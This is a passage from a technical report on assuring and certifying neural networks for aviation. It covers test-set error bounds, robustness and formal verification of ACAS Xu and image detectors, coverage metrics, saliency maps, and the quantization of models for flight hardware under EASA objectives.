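To get back to one percentage point, the team would need 34,500 encounters, which would take 3,450 flight hours at ten planned encounters an hour. The flying required in Pai's example grows in a similar way. An aircraft encounters about two "no entry" signs per flight, so if each sign counts as one sample, 26,393 samples require about 13,200 flights.

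The tolerances in the table are pessimistic because they allow for flights on which the network misses everything. If the miss rates on the 12 flights average 5% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, a conventional calculation from that spread gives a tolerance of about 3.5 points. That calculation assumes that miss rates are roughly normally distributed across flights, and 12 flights are too few to rule out a rare flight with a much higher miss rate.

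Correlation between frames weakens claims of very low error rates even more. Suppose the detector finds the aircraft in all 300,000 frames of a test. If the frames were independent, this would support a miss rate below 1 in 100,000. But they come from 1,000 encounters, which only support a claim that the detector fails in fewer than 0.3% of encounters. If it misses the aircraft in every frame of a failed encounter, the miss rate per frame could also be 0.3%, 300 times the claimed rate.

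Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, report a belief among reliability researchers that dependence between successive demands has a negligible effect when failures are rare or absent, though they ask for further study. This belief may hold for a protection system used a few times a year, but not for consecutive video frames.

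### New conditions and weak regions

A test-set bound holds for inputs drawn in the same way as the test set. Suppose 2% of operational images show snow-covered ground, the test set has none, and the network misses every aircraft over snow. The miss rate in operation is then almost 2 percentage points higher than the test could measure, twice the tolerance intended with 34,500 samples. For a claimed error rate of 1 in 100,000, one unfamiliar input in every 100,000 could account for the entire permitted error rate. The lower the claimed rate, the more the claim depends on how well the test set matches operation, and collecting more data of the same kind does not improve that match.

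When the team knows how the proportions differ, it can weight the results as described in the previous section. It has to keep the aircraft out of conditions it did not test, or detect those conditions in flight. Cima and colleagues say that any performance guarantee requires operational inputs to match the expected distribution. A good match can worsen as new types of drone appear or routes change. Zhao and colleagues describe such changes as a major challenge for every argument based on field testing.

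An average can also hide a region where the network performs poorly, as the glider example in the previous section showed. Computing a separate bound for each region avoids this, with δ divided among the regions so that all the bounds hold simultaneously.

The data requirement in the third section is 300 test encounters for each permitted pairing of aircraft category and distance, and there are 17 such pairings (see the previous section). Suppose the team takes one image from each encounter and wants to show a miss rate below 5%. To show this for a single pairing at 95% confidence, the network may miss at most 8 of the 300 aircraft. To show it for all 17 pairings together at 99.9% confidence, the network may miss at most 2 in each. A network that only just meets the requirement would miss about 15 in each pairing and fail, so a network needs a true miss rate well below 5% to pass a test of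 this size.

EASA goes further in objective LM-16 and expects the performance evaluation to cover all pairs of ODD parameters. The seven parameters in the third section have 577 pairs of bins. To show a miss rate below 5% in all of them at 99.9% confidence, the team needs about 259 encounters in each pair without a miss. One encounter counts towards many pairs, so the total could be as low as 12,400, or 1,240 hours of planned encounters. That is expensive but possible for a large programme. Testing narrower regions soon becomes unaffordable, and a region where the network performs poorly gets no bound of its own if nobody has defined it.

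### What MLEAP found about generalization

EASA expected the MLEAP project to refine its guidance on LM-04 and LM-14. One of the project's three tasks was to find quantifiable guarantees, and EASA linked that task to five of its objectives. The MLEAP Consortium reviewed the existing bounds and updated the first CoDANN report's classification of them.

The consortium's most useful finding is that some norm-based measures, which judge a network's complexity by the size of its weights, correlate negatively with generalization. An applicant who used one of these measures to choose between two networks could therefore pick the worse one. In theory, larger weights allow a larger gap between performance on training data and on unseen inputs. A bound on that gap can be mathematically correct and still rank networks in the wrong order, because it limits how large the gap can be but doesn't predict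 its actual size.

The consortium also listed common development mistakes, such as an unsuitable training objective, a poor data split, a model of the wrong complexity and misleading evaluation measures. Much of its advice is about achieving good generalization through sound development and then measuring it. The advice is sensible, but the applicant still has to rely mainly on the test set to get a number for LM-04.

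The project's targets were a word error rate of 10% in transcribing air traffic control speech and an accuracy of 95% in detecting damage to aircraft. Neither task is an avionics function, but a few thousand independent test samples are easily enough to verify targets like these.

### Recent proposals for statistical certificates

Several research groups have tried to supplement a limited number of tests with other evidence. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) combines theoretical guarantees with practical development measures in a single certification argument. Other proposals change the calculation used to estimate performance.

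Formally proving a network correct on some inputs can reduce the number of samples needed to estimate its performance on the rest. *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024) shows that a bound tightens in proportion to the share of inputs proven correct. If a proof covers 90% of operational inputs, all errors must lie in the other 10%, so a tolerance of 0.1 there amounts to 0.01 overall. Meeting that tolerance at 99.9% confidence takes 345 samples from the unproven part, or about 3,450 from all operational inputs, instead of the 34,500 needed without the proof. But a proof needs an exact statement of the correct output, which exists for collision-avoidance tables but not for photographs of aircraft.

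Zhao and colleagues instead count the development work as evidence. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only a partial belief about the failure rate, and the calculation uses the least favourable case consistent with it. Suppose the assessors are 90% sure, from the way the team built the network, that its failure rate is at most 1 in a million. After about 83,000 independent tests without a failure, they can be 95% sure that it is below 1 in 100,000. If they start only 50% sure, they need about 327,000 tests, more than the 300,000 in the table above. The reduction in testing therefore depends almost entirely on the initial 90%, and there is no agreed way to derive that figure from development records.

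In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) model the regulation of AI in general on aviation. An authority would first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. The developer would then run two existing statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, which need no access to the network's weights. RoMA makes many copies of one input, each with small random changes, and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer for each copy. It fits a bell curve to these scores and uses it to calculate how often the network would give a wrong answer. gRoMA repeats this for many inputs of one category, averages the results and uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate a margin of error.

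The tools are fast. On networks of 300 neurons for the drone collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, RoMA's estimates came within 1% of the exact values and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. That is useful for comparing networks, but three problems limit it as evidence for LM-04:

- gRoMA starts only from inputs that the network classifies correctly. A detector that misses 5% of aircraft outright could still get a perfect score on the other 95%, so the developer also needs an ordinary test-set bound.
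- A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ lies about six standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve, and 1,000 samples rarely reach much beyond three. If one change in 100,000 triggered a different kind of failure, 1,000 samples would have only a 1% chance of including it. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores do not always follow a bell curve.
- Reducing gRoMA's margin of error to 10⁻⁹ at 99.9% confidence would take about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ inputs.

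Levy and Perl cite aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for flight control as proof that complex systems can meet a measurable threshold. But suppliers rely on development assurance for flight software, so a statistical certificate would require a measurement that aviation has never made.

### Whether any bound could reach DAL A or B

Suppose a network alone had to fail in fewer than 1 in 10 million encounters for DAL B, or 1 in a billion for DAL A. By the fleet calculation in the second section, showing this would take 30 million or 3 billion encounters without a failure. At ten planned encounters an hour, that is 3 million or 300 million flight hours. A simulator could produce the encounters, but the DAL A claim would be false if even one real encounter in a billion caused a failure that the simulator did not reproduce.

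Conservative Bayesian inference still requires too much testing. Even with 90% initial confidence in a rate ten times better than the target, it would take 830 million encounters to show a rate of 1 in a billion. Therefore, no statistical method described here can show that a camera-based network meets such a rate. The network may not have to meet it alone, because other parts of the system can catch some of its errors. The system safety assessment addresses this.

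If a network has few enough possible inputs, the team can check them all instead of estimating its performance. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* does this for two simplified collision-avoidance systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. The networks imitate tables with about 2 million and 36 million entries, respectively. On average, they gave the right advice for 99.65% of the HCAS inputs and 97.77% of the VCAS inputs. The developers stored the remaining cases in a separate table, which the system uses instead of the network for those inputs, so its output is correct for every entry in the original tables. They argue that this satisfies LM-04 without any statistics, because the error on the checked inputs is known to be zero.

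That is much stronger evidence than a test-set bound, but it covers only the listed points. Real encounters nearly always fall between them, so the supplier also needs either an argument about how the system rounds its inputs or a proof that covers the gaps. An earlier version of the method checked continuous regions, but for a narrower set of conditions. The approach also cannot extend to cameras, because the number of possible colour tiles of just 512 by 512 pixels, with 256 brightness levels per colour, is about 1.9 million digits long.

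## Testing robustness and looking for unintended behaviour

The bounds in the previous section describe average performance on inputs like those in the test set. A network can meet such a bound and still change its answer when a few pixels get slightly brighter, fail in fog, or respond to something that no requirement mentions. The supplier needs separate evidence on each of these points:

| Question | Example for the traffic detector | EASA objectives | Main methods |
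|---|---|---|---|
| Does the output stay stable when the input changes slightly? | Sensor noise shifts each pixel by one brightness level | LM-12 | Perturbation tests, formal verification |
| Does the network cope with abnormal inputs and the edges of the ODD? | Fog, or an aircraft close to the sun | LM-13 | Targeted test cases, adversarial search |
| Does the network do anything nobody asked for? | It reports an aircraft wherever the lens has a smear | No single objective; LM-16, EXP-02 and EXP-03 contribute | Coverage analysis, explanation methods |

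EASA treats stability and robustness as separate properties, while the ISO/IEC standards use "robustness" for both. LM-12, the objective for stability, applies to the whole ODD, including ordinary inputs, edge cases and corner cases. LM-13, the objective for robustness, adds out-of-distribution inputs and "adversarial" test cases, which testers design to disrupt the network without starting from a requirement. A third objective, LM-11, concerns the stability of the training process.

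Neither LM-12 nor LM-13 has a pass mark. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report meant to inform the FAA, also calls for evidence about unseen, disturbed and unexpected inputs. It doesn't specify how much evidence is enough at each level of criticality, so the supplier has to propose an amount and defend it.

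### The definition of local robustness

Let f be the network, x an input, and δ the largest change to consider. The network is locally robust at x if every input x′ that satisfies the first condition also satisfies the second:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ implies f(x′) = f(x)

The distance ‖x′ − x‖ is often measured as the largest change in any single pixel. For a network that outputs a number instead of a category, EASA's MLEAP project uses a looser definition of robustness that allows the output to change by less than a tolerance ε.

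A network can be robust without being correct. One that always reports "no aircraft" is perfectly robust, so robustness results are useful only for inputs that the network already handles correctly. These results are also local, because a proof for one image doesn't apply to another. A global property covers the entire operational design domain, but engineers can usually state one only when the inputs have a physical meaning, such as distance or speed.

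The choice of δ matters as much as the test result. Suppose a distant aircraft is 10 brightness levels darker than the sky around it. Raising the aircraft's pixels by 5 levels and lowering the sky's by 5 makes the aircraft disappear, so no detector could be both correct and robust at δ = 5 for that image. It is better to base δ on the measured noise of the actual camera.

### Perturbation tests

The simplest test applies a realistic disturbance to the test images at increasing strength and measures performance at each step. The MLEAP Consortium did this with YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, which it had trained to find two kinds of dent in aircraft skin. The consortium applied blur, noise and extra brightness to 522 test images at intensities from 0 to 9.

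The detector failed on both kinds of dent under motion blur and changes in brightness. Under general blur, its performance collapsed at most intensities for one kind, while for the other it fell sharply and then levelled off at around 30%. An overall score would have hidden this difference, which suggests that the training data or the difficulty of the task was uneven between the two kinds.

The test could not show how much motion blur the traffic detector tolerates, because it added blur in steps of 10 pixels and the aircraft the detector has to find is only 9 pixels long. A supplier should measure how far the image moves during an exposure on the real aircraft and choose the blur steps around that value.

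A supplier can learn something from a robustness test only if the network works on undisturbed inputs. In MLEAP's tests on air traffic control speech, the consortium shortened recordings by 5% per step to imitate faster talkers, and two speech recognition systems held up fairly well until the recordings were 25% shorter. But when one of the systems was tested on speakers with German, Swiss-German and Swiss-French accents, its word error rate was already about 0.9 before the consortium changed the speed, so there was little performance left to lose.

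### Adversarial search

Testing with random noise rarely reveals the most damaging small change. For example, a detector might multiply each input value by a weight of +w or −w and add the results. A colour tile of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values. If noise moves each value up or down by one level at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically shifts by about √786,432 × w, or 887w. Someone who knows the weights can choose each direction so that the effects add up. This shifts the score by 786,432w, about 887 times as much, although each value still changes by only one level.

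Real networks are more complicated, but they often behave similarly when the input changes only slightly. A search program calculates how the error responds to each pixel, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, and repeats this without exceeding δ. If the network's answer changes, the tester has found a counterexample, but the search can miss counterexamples that exist.

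EASA suggests adding the adversarial inputs to the training data and retraining the network. This often helps, but the supplier must then repeat the earlier tests, as after any retraining. The new network will also have its own adversarial inputs, which tests using the old ones may not find.

How much these inputs matter for safety depends on how they could arise. Sensor noise is extremely unlikely to produce one, because it would have to change hundreds of thousands of values in a particular way. An attacker could produce one deliberately, but EASA deals with attacks mainly through its information security objectives. A search over physically plausible changes, such as the position of a glare spot or the density of fog, is more relevant to accidental failures. It also has far fewer values to adjust, so the tester can explore them more thoroughly.

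### Proving a property for every input in a range

Formal verification replaces sampling with a proof, which can cover a set of inputs too large for any test campaign to try one by one. For example, if each pixel in a 50 by 50 grey patch may stay the same or move by one level in either direction, there are 3²⁵⁰⁰ possible images, a number with 1,193 digits.

One example is a tiny network with inputs a and b. ReLU, the rectified linear unit from the first section, turns negative numbers into zero.

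y = ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a − b), with a between 0.9 and 1.1 and b between 0.4 and 0.6

The supplier wants to prove that y is always at least 0.7. Interval analysis, the simplest method, works out a range for each node and combines the ranges:

1. a + b lies between 1.3 and 1.7.
2. a − b lies between 0.3 and 0.7.
3. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged.
4. y therefore lies between 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4.

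The lower limit of 0.6 is too low to prove the claim, but the claim is true. Since both nodes are positive, y = (a + b) − (a − b) = 2b, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Interval analysis gets 0.6 by subtracting the largest a − b, which needs a = 1.1, from the smallest a + b, which needs a = 0.9. The input a cannot have both values at once.

This kind of error is safe but inconvenient. The calculated range always contains the true one, so the method never proves a false claim, but it can fail to prove a true one. There are several ways to close the gap:

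- **Divide the inputs.** If a is between 0.9 and 1.0, interval analysis gives y ≥ 1.3 − 0.6 = 0.7. If a is between 1.0 and 1.1, it gives y ≥ 1.4 − 0.7 = 0.7. The two halves together prove the claim.
- **Keep track of shared inputs.** Methods based on shapes called zonotopes store each node as a formula in the original inputs. Here the two a terms cancel, leaving the exact range.
- **Solve the problem exactly.** A solver writes the network as a set of linear equations and searches for an input that makes y less than 0.7. If it shows that none exists, the claim is proven.

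The exact method needs more computation when a node's input can be either positive or negative. Suppose b may go up to 1.2. Then a − b lies between −0.3 and 0.7, so the solver has to prove the claim for two cases instead of one. If a ≥ b, then y = 2b, which is at least 0.8. If a < b, the second node outputs zero and y = a + b, which is more than 1.8. The claim is still true in both cases.

With n such undecided nodes, there are up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 nodes. Good solvers avoid most of them, because a few early choices often settle many later nodes, but the worst case remains exponential. Dividing the inputs has a similar problem, because the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving each of five inputs gives only 32 boxes, but halving each of the 786,432 values in an image tile gives far too many to check.

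### The ACAS Xu networks, from Reluplex to now

The drone collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu became the standard test for these methods because its networks are small and their inputs have physical meanings. The research version has 45 networks, each with five inputs, six hidden layers, 300 nodes and about 13,000 trainable values. Each network scores five options: no alert, a weak left turn, a strong left turn, a weak right turn and a strong right turn.

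*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested ten properties of these networks with a solver of the same name. One property requires that a network never advise a strong turn when the other aircraft is far above or below. The solver extends a standard method for linear problems and splits a node into its two cases only when necessary. It proved most of the properties and found counterexamples to others, but one property took about 50 hours for a single network, and the solver ran out of time on the strong-turn property.

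By 2024, that property was within reach. The MLEAP Consortium used Nnenum, a tool that carries whole sets of inputs through a network and divides them where a node switches between zero and a positive output. MLEAP's results were as follows:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9, 10 | Proven for every network to which the property applies |
| 2 | 35 counterexamples |
| 7 (no strong turn at large vertical separation) | Counterexample |
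| 8 | Counterexample |

Verification tools have improved substantially since Reluplex. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for these tools, still uses the ACAS Xu networks, and the leading tools solve nearly all of those cases within the limit of roughly two minutes each. The competition also includes an image classifier with about 138 million weights, but only with very small changes to the image.

A counterexample is useful to a developer, but it doesn't show how much of the input range is unsafe. Nnenum doesn't separate the safe part of the range from the rest, which the consortium regretted because engineers could have used that boundary to design a fallback. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes an earlier study that divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes. A fast approximate tool checked every box first, then slower solvers, including Reluplex, checked the boxes it could not decide.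 This makes good use of both kinds of tool, although the study covered only one vertical situation and one pair of speeds.

Even a complete set of proofs about single outputs would not establish that the aircraft stay apart, because a collision develops over many successive decisions. Reachability analysis therefore combines the network with a model of how the aircraft move and calculates which positions they could reach. The MLEAP Consortium cites a simulated encounter in which the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before a near-collision, probably because the bearing to the other aircraft had passed from −180° to 180°. These two values represent the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

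The consortium also argues that ReLU networks almost satisfy LM-12 automatically, because their response is linear within each region. This doesn't follow, since a linear response can still be steep. The consortium itself notes that the scores for two options may differ by only 1%, so a small error can change the advice.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites a comparison of verification tools for collision avoidance in which no tool was both complete and scalable. A complete tool always reaches a definite answer if it has enough time, and the supplier can usually allow enough time for networks the size of ACAS Xu.

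### Verifying networks that process images

Image networks have many more inputs and nodes, and verification results for them are much weaker. MLEAP tried three, of increasing size.

The smallest network was part of a spacecraft landing system and classified 32-by-32-pixel images by whether they contained a crater. The consortium tried to prove that the classification would stay the same if every pixel's value changed by up to one or two levels. It compared zonotopes with polytopes, which are more precise but take longer to calculate.

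| Method | Images proven at ±1 level | Images proven at ±2 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes | 1,129 of 1,312 (86%) | 72 of 1,312 (5%) |
| Polytopes | 1,212 of 1,312 (92%) | 157 of 1,312 (12%) |

An image may go unproven because the network is unstable near it or because the approximation is too loose, and the table doesn't show which. The fall from 92% to 12% therefore doesn't mean that 80% of the images have a counterexample at two levels. The polytopes proved over 80 more images than the zonotopes at each strength, so at least that many of the zonotope failures came from the method. An adversarial search on the unproven images would separate real counterexamples from undecided cases.

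The consortium had more success when it considered only a disturbance that the camera would encounter in practice, the bright streaks that gamma radiation leaves on an image. For half of the images, it proved that the classification would hold however bright the pixels in a specified streak became. The proofs also revealed a weakness in the training, because at full brightness they succeeded for 68% of the images in one class but only 25% in the other.

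The next network was a small version of the YOLOv3 detector, used on road scenes of 640 by 640 pixels. With noise on 1% to 15% of the image, each analysis took between 15 and 75 minutes. A detector calculates a huge number of candidate boxes and discards most of them, so, without filtering, the analysis produced result files of several hundred gigabytes.

The largest network analysed was the YOLOv5 dent detector, with more than 21 million parameters. On 48 images, it correctly classified 61 of 105 boxes. When pixel values on and around a box could change by about one level, every box kept its classification, including the misclassified ones. For larger changes, the approximation was too loose to give a meaningful result. Each analysis took about half an hour. At that speed, checking one image from each of the 5,100 test encounters planned for the traffic detector would take about 106 days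 on one computer. Using several computers would make this practical, but the check would only establish stability against very faint noise.

To speed up the YOLOv5 analysis, the consortium replaced the network's activation function with a simpler one and retrained it. For one kind of dent, the new network's average precision was about 15%, compared with 67% for the original. The proofs apply to the new network, but the blur and brightness tests described earlier used the original, so a supplier could not combine the two as evidence for one product. A supplier that wants formal proofs should choose, before training starts, an architecture that the tools can handle.

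EASA calls formal methods promising for LM-13 but says they appear limited to local evaluations. The MLEAP Consortium recommends formal methods mainly for LM-12, and statistical tests and expert-designed scenarios for LM-13. This division is sensible because fog and snow are hard to express as a range of pixel values.

### Whether training gives a stable result

LM-11 concerns how much the trained network changes when the training data change slightly. If removing a few images produces a very different network, the original's good results may be partly due to luck.

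MLEAP tested this by removing images and retraining. The crater classifier had about 1,000 training images and started at 97% accuracy, which varied by up to 20 percentage points as the consortium removed more data. Accuracy fell when about 10% of the images were gone and recovered at 12%. The images removed before the fall mostly showed craters from directly above, while those removed before the recovery showed them at an angle. Removing the second group restored the balance between the two views. The experiment exposed a gap in the data requirements, which had treated "crater" as a single category.

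A network for classifying heartbeats had 50,000 training examples per class, yet removing one example from each class changed its test accuracy by around 10 points. The consortium could not tell how much of this came from the data and how much from the training algorithm. Retraining the network several times on the full dataset with different random starting weights would be a useful control. If accuracy varies just as much, the missing examples are not the cause.

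Computing time may be the biggest obstacle to LM-11. The original training of the dent detector took four days, so 100 repetitions would take over a year on the same machine. The consortium therefore varied only the final stage of training on dent images, which took minutes. Precision for one kind of dent stayed near 55% even with more than 60% of those images removed. The project's graphics processor had too little memory for the larger speech recognition networks, and a single training run on the ordinary processor would have taken an estimated 2,000 days. The consortium warns that an auditor checking such evidence might need access to the supplier's computers.

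### Replacements for structural coverage

In ordinary software, structural coverage reveals code that can't be traced to any requirement. None of these tests does the same for a neural network. Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed the closest analogue, neuron coverage, in *DeepXplore* (2017). It is the share of nodes whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input.

The tiny network above shows why a high neuron coverage score means little. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, its nodes output 1.5 and 0.5. Both are above zero, so this one test achieves 100% neuron coverage. But it doesn't cover the case where b is greater than a, when the second node switches off and the network calculates a + b instead of 2b.

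Stricter metrics require the tests to turn each node both on and off, or divide its output range into bins and count how many the tests reach. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* proposed criteria modelled on MC/DC, the metric for DAL A software. These catch the missing case here, but a large network's behaviour depends on combinations of nodes, and 300 nodes have up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns. Testing all of these patterns is impossible, and metrics that count only individual nodes or pairs are too easy to satisfy.

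*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) examines whether tests with higher neuron coverage find more faults. The researchers changed existing adversarial search programs to favour inputs that activate more neurons. The resulting tests found fewer defects, looked less natural, and were more biased towards particular outputs. This is strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a target, although it doesn't rule out every other metric. A supplier might still use one to notice that a group of test images activates unusual neurons, but a coverage percentage should carry little weight in a certification argument.

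Under LM-16, besides the pairs of ODD parameters discussed earlier, EASA asks the supplier to confirm that its tests cover the requirements and that its stability checks cover the whole ODD. It doesn't ask for neuron coverage. Measuring coverage of the inputs makes more sense for a network than measuring coverage of its structure, but it cannot reveal how the network responds to something nobody thought of.

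Unwanted functions can also come with a purchased model. EASA's objective RU-03 requires the supplier to analyse the functions it doesn't use and prepare to deactivate them. This is harder in a neural network than in conventional software, where a programmer can often isolate such a function. A general-purpose detector might recognise 80 kinds of object, of which the supplier needs three. The supplier can remove the other 77 outputs, but the three it keeps depend on the same underlying weights. What the network learned about birds or kites may therefore still affect how it responds to a drone.

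### Heatmaps and other explanations for developers

Cima and colleagues examined whether explanation methods could fill gaps like these in learning assurance. EASA adopted the idea and says its development explainability objectives EXP-02 and EXP-03 strengthen confidence that a network has no unintended function. Explanations for pilots serve a different purpose and belong in the design of the whole system.

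A heatmap colours each part of an image by its influence on the output. Engineers can make one by calculating how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, or by covering one patch at a time and seeing when the detection disappears. If the traffic detector's heatmaps highlight the horizon instead of the aircraft, the network may have learned that aircraft usually appear just above the horizon. It could then pass the tests but miss an aircraft seen against the ground.

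In MLEAP's work on dents, the heatmap for one high-scoring box matched the dent, while the heatmap for a lower-scoring box highlighted pixels unrelated to it. The lower-scoring box also did worse in the formal analysis. Under small changes, the range of the network's score for whether it contained an object was over 100 times wider than for the high-scoring box. When two methods agree, a developer has good reason to look for more examples of that kind of dent. In the heartbeat data, the consortium found wrong labels on several of the unstable examples, so stability analysis can also help to clean a dataset.

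Heatmaps are much less reliable as proof that a network works for the right reasons. Different methods can give contradictory maps for the same output, and the MLEAP Consortium notes that experts may disagree about whether a map is acceptable. The consortium's maps for speech recognition highlighted parts of the recording that did not match the word in question. The network may have been using context legitimately, but the consortium could not interpret the result.

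Some saliency maps hardly depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers. Some explanation methods still produced nearly the same heatmaps, because they mostly traced the edges in the image. A developer who saw such a map outlining an aircraft would learn little about the network. The randomisation test is easy to repeat on the supplier's own network, and this should be done before anyone relies on the maps.

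A heatmap is best treated as a source of hypotheses. If it suggests that the detector relies on the horizon, the team can move the same aircraft to different heights in otherwise unchanged images and measure the miss rate at each height. If the miss rate rises sharply once the aircraft is below the horizon, the team has found a dependence that the requirements don't cover, and can add aircraft seen against the ground to the data requirements and the tests.

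## Moving the model to flight hardware and changing it later

The tests described so far mostly run on the developers' computers and use the trained network before conversion. The aircraft carries a converted copy, often smaller and running on a different chip. Each conversion step can change the network's output, so the supplier has to show that its test results also hold for the converted copy.

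Cima and colleagues distinguish the learning environment, the hardware and software on which developers train the model, from the inference environment, the hardware and software that run it in the aircraft. The learning environment typically consists of powerful graphics processors, sometimes rented from a cloud provider, and a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. The inference environment must process every image on time and meet avionics standards.

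It is hard to establish exactly what the learning environment computes. In April 2021, TensorFlow alone had more than 9,500 C++ source files and 3,000 Python ones, and it often runs on chipmakers' closed-source drivers.

### From the trained network to the flying copy

| Step | What the tools do | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Remove the parts that only training needs, and write the network in a neutral file format | Two frameworks may handle special cases, default settings or the encoding of images differently |
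| Pruning | Delete weights that contribute little, usually followed by more training | The remaining weights, and so potentially every output |
| Quantization | Replace 32-bit numbers with smaller ones, often 8-bit integers | Every number shifts slightly, and values outside the chosen range get cut off |
| Compilation | Merge operations and choose a fast way to calculate each layer | The order of the additions, and so the rounding |
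| Execution | Run the compiled network on the chip | Rounding again, because chips differ in how many digits they keep between operations |

Some export errors are obvious. During training, dropout switches off nodes at random so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. If the export tool left dropout on, the detector would give different answers to the same image. Other errors are easier to miss. If the flight software supplied colours in the order blue, green, red to a network trained on red, green, blue, the detector might still find most dark aircraft against a bright sky and do worse only where colour matters.

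The neutral format still leaves some ambiguity. A popular choice is ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), which lists the network's operations, their connections and the weights. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) points out that ONNX leaves out critical details of some operations and doesn't define what happens when a result is too large for its number format. A working group has started work on a stricter version for safety-related uses.

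The order of additions can change the result because computers round after each operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer adds the 1 first, because representable numbers of that size are 8 apart and the 1 is rounded away. If the computer subtracts first, the answer is 1. Differences in a real network are normally tiny, but a chip that adds many numbers in parallel may not give exactly the same result twice.

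Pruning changes the network much more than reordering does. Cima and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and colleagues that removed about 30% of the operations from two image classifiers. The error rates changed only slightly, from 6.75% to 6.60% and from 6.96% to 6.94%. These rates are averages, so the pruned classifiers may get different images wrong than the originals did.

### Rounding weights to 8 bits

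Quantization to 8 bits cuts the memory for 100 million weights from 400 megabytes to 100 and lets the chip use simpler arithmetic. With n bits, 2ⁿ evenly spaced levels cover the range from α to β, so the spacing is:

s = (β − α) ÷ (2ⁿ − 1)

The chip stores each value x as x ÷ s, rounded to the nearest integer, where s is the scale factor. For weights between −1 and 1, s = 2 ÷ 255 ≈ 0.00784. A weight of 0.5 becomes 63.75, which rounds to 64 and represents 64 × s ≈ 0.50196.

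Rounding moves a weight by at most half the spacing, or 0.00392. Suppose a node has 1,000 inputs, all equal to 1, and adds up their weights. There are two ways to estimate how far off the sum can be:

- **Worst case.** If every weight moves by the maximum in the same direction, the error is 1,000 × 0.00392 ≈ 3.9.
- **Typical case.** If the rounding errors are independent and spread evenly over their range, each has a standard deviation of s ÷ √12 ≈ 0.00226. The standard deviation of the sum is √1,000 × 0.00226 ≈ 0.07.

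An assurance argument can be based on 3.9 as a limit, because that figure doesn't depend on any assumption about the errors. The typical figure of 0.07 is not a limit, since even with independent errors, about a third of such sums would be off by more than that. The errors may also be related. For example, if all 1,000 weights were 0.5, each would move up by 0.00196, and the sum would be off by almost 2. The typical figure is useful for deciding how many bits to try.

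The supplier can do better than either figure because it knows the weights. Once the weights are frozen, engineers can calculate each rounding error exactly. If the inputs can take any value from 0 to 1, the largest possible total error is the sum of all the upward rounding errors or of all the downward ones, whichever is bigger. For weights spread evenly over the range, this limit is about 1, which is a quarter of the general worst case and just as certain.

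All these figures are for a single node. Later layers can enlarge the error, and a worst-case bound for a whole image detector is usually too loose to be useful, for the same reason that interval analysis was too loose in the previous section.

The outputs of each layer also need rounding, but developers don't know their range in advance. In static quantization, they run a representative set of images through the network and use the results to fix the ranges. If the largest output for those images was 6 and glare in flight produces a 9, the network treats it as 6. Dynamic quantization calculates the range for each image, which takes time. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during training, so the weights adapt to it. This seems the best choice for a safety-related detector because developers see most of the accuracy loss before they test the trained model.

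### Proving that properties survive, or testing again

A supplier can try to carry its results over from the trained model to the converted copy. Cima and colleagues describe conditions of different strength that would allow this:

| Condition | Example for the traffic detector | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Same output for every input | Every box and confidence is identical | Every property of the outputs |
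| Nearly the same output for every input | No confidence differs by more than 0.02 | Performance, with a smaller margin |
| Same or nearly the same output on average | The two versions agree on 99% of aircraft | Average performance only, with a smaller margin |

Suppose the trained model misses 3% of aircraft, and a detection requires a confidence of at least 0.5. If no confidence can shift by more than 0.02, the only additional aircraft the copy can miss are those the original scored between 0.5 and 0.52. If 0.4% of aircraft fall in that band, the copy misses at most 3.4%. If instead the two versions agree on 99% of aircraft on average, the copy misses at most 4%. But gliders made up only 0.5% of encounters in the earlier example, so the 1% on which the versions disagree could include every glider.

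These conditions are hard to prove when the learning environment is opaque or when pruning has changed the weights. The team can instead measure performance again on the flight hardware. The test-set bound then applies to the converted copy, which avoids most doubts about the conversion. If the team has already tested the trained model on the same images, it should count the copy as another candidate when it calculates the bound.

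Cima and colleagues warn that flight hardware is not built to process large datasets, but a test set is manageable. If the team used all 300 frames from each of the 5,100 test encounters planned for the traffic detector, it would have 1.53 million images, which would take about three days to process at six images a second. Repeating the test at ten strengths of blur would take another month on one flight unit, or less on several.

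Cima and colleagues recommend combining both approaches. Developers first do any pruning or quantization that needs extra training, then verify the trained model. They assess the effect of each later transformation, mainly to trace the transformed model back to the original. Finally, they verify on the flight hardware any property they could not carry over with enough confidence.

EASA's objectives allow either approach. Under IMP-04, the applicant must identify every transformation made after training and validate its effect. A different arithmetic is acceptable if the outputs stay within tolerances set beforehand, but a change that affects behaviour or performance must go back to the learning process. Pruning will nearly always require this, and 8-bit quantization may too. IMP-06 requires evidence that the transformations have not harmed the model's properties, and EASA expects that providing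 it will take formal methods or similar techniques.

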